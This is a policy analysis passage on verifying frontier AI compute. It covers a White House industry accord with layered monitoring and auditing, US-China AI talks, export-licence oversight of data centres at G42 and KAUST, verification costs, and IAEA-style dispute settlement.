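The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the US Commerce Department, which had a broader mandate to collect measurements under an order President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and required owners of clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) to report the clusters' location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

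In June 2026, Trump ordered a framework under which developers can volunteer their models for government review before release. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not say whether they would publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging them to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers ask for compute figures.

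The UK institute also depends on developers' cooperation. Tests of a finished model show what it can do, but they are poor evidence of how much compute went into it or whether the developer has a stronger one in-house. A verification body would need staff who understand the technology and already deal with the companies, and both institutes could still supply them.

### Private auditors and the White House accord

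On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have a board committee oversee all three. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

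None of the four layers mentions compute, chips or energy. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text at length, the auditor is to judge whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The controls cover matters such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and models that break into other systems.

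The administration met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes a further promise in the White House statement to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by the same day. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Like the accord, the published commitments include no resource measurement.

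The auditors may need some resource data anyway. The accord says companies should monitor their models during training, and an auditor can't confirm that a company monitors every training run without a complete list of the runs. The surest way to check the list is to compare it with what each of the company's chip clusters was doing and when. An auditor who did this would also have most of what they needed to check a compute allocation disclosure.

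An auditor's right to request information depends on her contract with the company. The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules has a similar gap. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the proposal's main requirements, including third-party audits, depend on earlier steps that the proposal never states. Audits required by state law, such as those in Illinois from 2028, may face the same difficulty unless someone specifies what an auditor of an AI company must examine.

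The evaluators that Anthropic has promised to host would have more direct access to the evidence than a visiting auditor. Someone with an employee's access could look at the system that assigns jobs to chips and ask staff about any job she didn't recognise. But the promise is voluntary, so Anthropic decides how far the access extends and could later withdraw it. An evaluator at one company also can't see chips that a partner runs for that company.

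### The US–China dialogue

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments. They describe talks to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and do not mention counting chips or measuring compute.

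The plans had grown only slightly by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They scheduled the next round of talks, led by Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced the next day that they would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or how they would apply.

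Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Resource indicators would help little, because a system that waits for an officer's approval uses about as much compute as one that doesn't.

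The incident channel could still grow into an institution. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. An agreement to give notice of large training runs would need the same arrangements, with the threshold set in FLOP.

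Even this may be ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. Enforcing such a rule would require data-centre operators outside China to know who is renting their chips, so American officials may soon want usage records from operators abroad while the dialogue with China does not cover the subject.

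### Oversight of exported chips at G42

Some overseas operators already accept American oversight in return for chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, runs its computing under an "Assurance Compute Framework", inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) reports that the US government has validated this environment. The principle is to build checks into a data centre from the start, so that it continuously produces evidence of compliance.

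The paper describes a second case at KAUST, a Saudi research university with one of the fastest supercomputers in the Middle East. The Commerce Department attached conditions to the export licence for the machine's AI chips, and KAUST designed its controls to meet them. A consultant approved by the department independently checks compliance. The rule-maker, the operator and the overseer are separate, as they would be under a treaty.

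Alvarez & Marsal is that consultant at KAUST, and members of its team helped design G42's environment while they worked for another firm. The paper discloses both facts and asks readers to weigh its analysis accordingly, since it recommends making third-party oversight a regular part of chip exports. Its summary cites the supercomputer's ranking and G42's AI models as evidence that the approach works. These show that oversight needn't prevent useful work, but they provide little evidence about whether it would catch an operator who cheated.

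The paper also acknowledges that both projects had unusual advantages, including backing from heads of state and individually negotiated licence conditions. It leaves open how to accredit overseers, prevent conflicts of interest, avoid dependence on a few firms, and decide who is liable when oversight fails.

This kind of oversight relies on an unequal relationship. If G42 broke its conditions, the United States could refuse the next shipment of chips, but no foreign consultant checks American data centres in return. The threat is weaker against China, which makes its own chips. The aim is also narrower, because export conditions are meant to keep chips from unauthorised users and don't necessarily limit how large a model approved users may train.

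### Who pays, and who sees the raw data

Member states fund the IAEA through contributions based largely on their wealth. Its safeguards cost somewhat more than €150 million a year. AI verification could easily cost more, because there is so much hardware to cover. A site with 10,000 H100s, at about $31,000 each, has $310 million worth of chips. Cankaya's design allows verification to cost up to 10% of that, or $31 million. At that ceiling, verifying five or six such sites would cost as much as all of the IAEA's safeguards.

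Operators would therefore probably have to pay for much of the equipment. An auditor whose next contract depends on the company she audits has a reason to avoid awkward findings. This is a weakness of the White House accord. A treaty could collect a levy on each registered chip and let the agency choose and pay the inspectors.

The IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential and reports its conclusions to its members. Krawec would treat hardware inventories the same way. More sensitive records, such as a company's code or its customers' conversations, could stay inside sealed machines like those in Cankaya's design. But if the agency sees only that a record failed a check, it will struggle to convince other governments that the failure was a violation, so the parties would need to agree in advance which records inspectors may open after a failed check and who else may see them.

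### Disputed readings and findings of breach

A sound measurement can fail to settle a dispute, as happened with North Korea in the early 1990s. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the site and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times, but they could not tell how much was missing. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, citing American satellite images. North Korea called the sites military and refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

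The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for split samples to help settle such arguments. The inspected state may keep a portion of each sample inspectors take, and at least two laboratories analyse the rest. Records of a disputed AI workload would be easier to share, because a copy is identical to the original. Each side could rerun the workload on its own cluster, as Cankaya proposes. A disputed reading from a power or current sensor is harder to settle, because nobody can go back and repeat the measurement. The parties could install two sensors on the same cable, one for each side, and agree beforehand how far apart the readings may be.

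If the technical argument remains unresolved, a political body has to decide. At the IAEA this is the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The board did so with North Korea in April 1993. The IAEA can do little more than suspend a state's membership rights and withdraw its technical assistance. The Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto them. If inspectors found that either had broken an AI agreement, any penalty would have to come from the other party and its allies.
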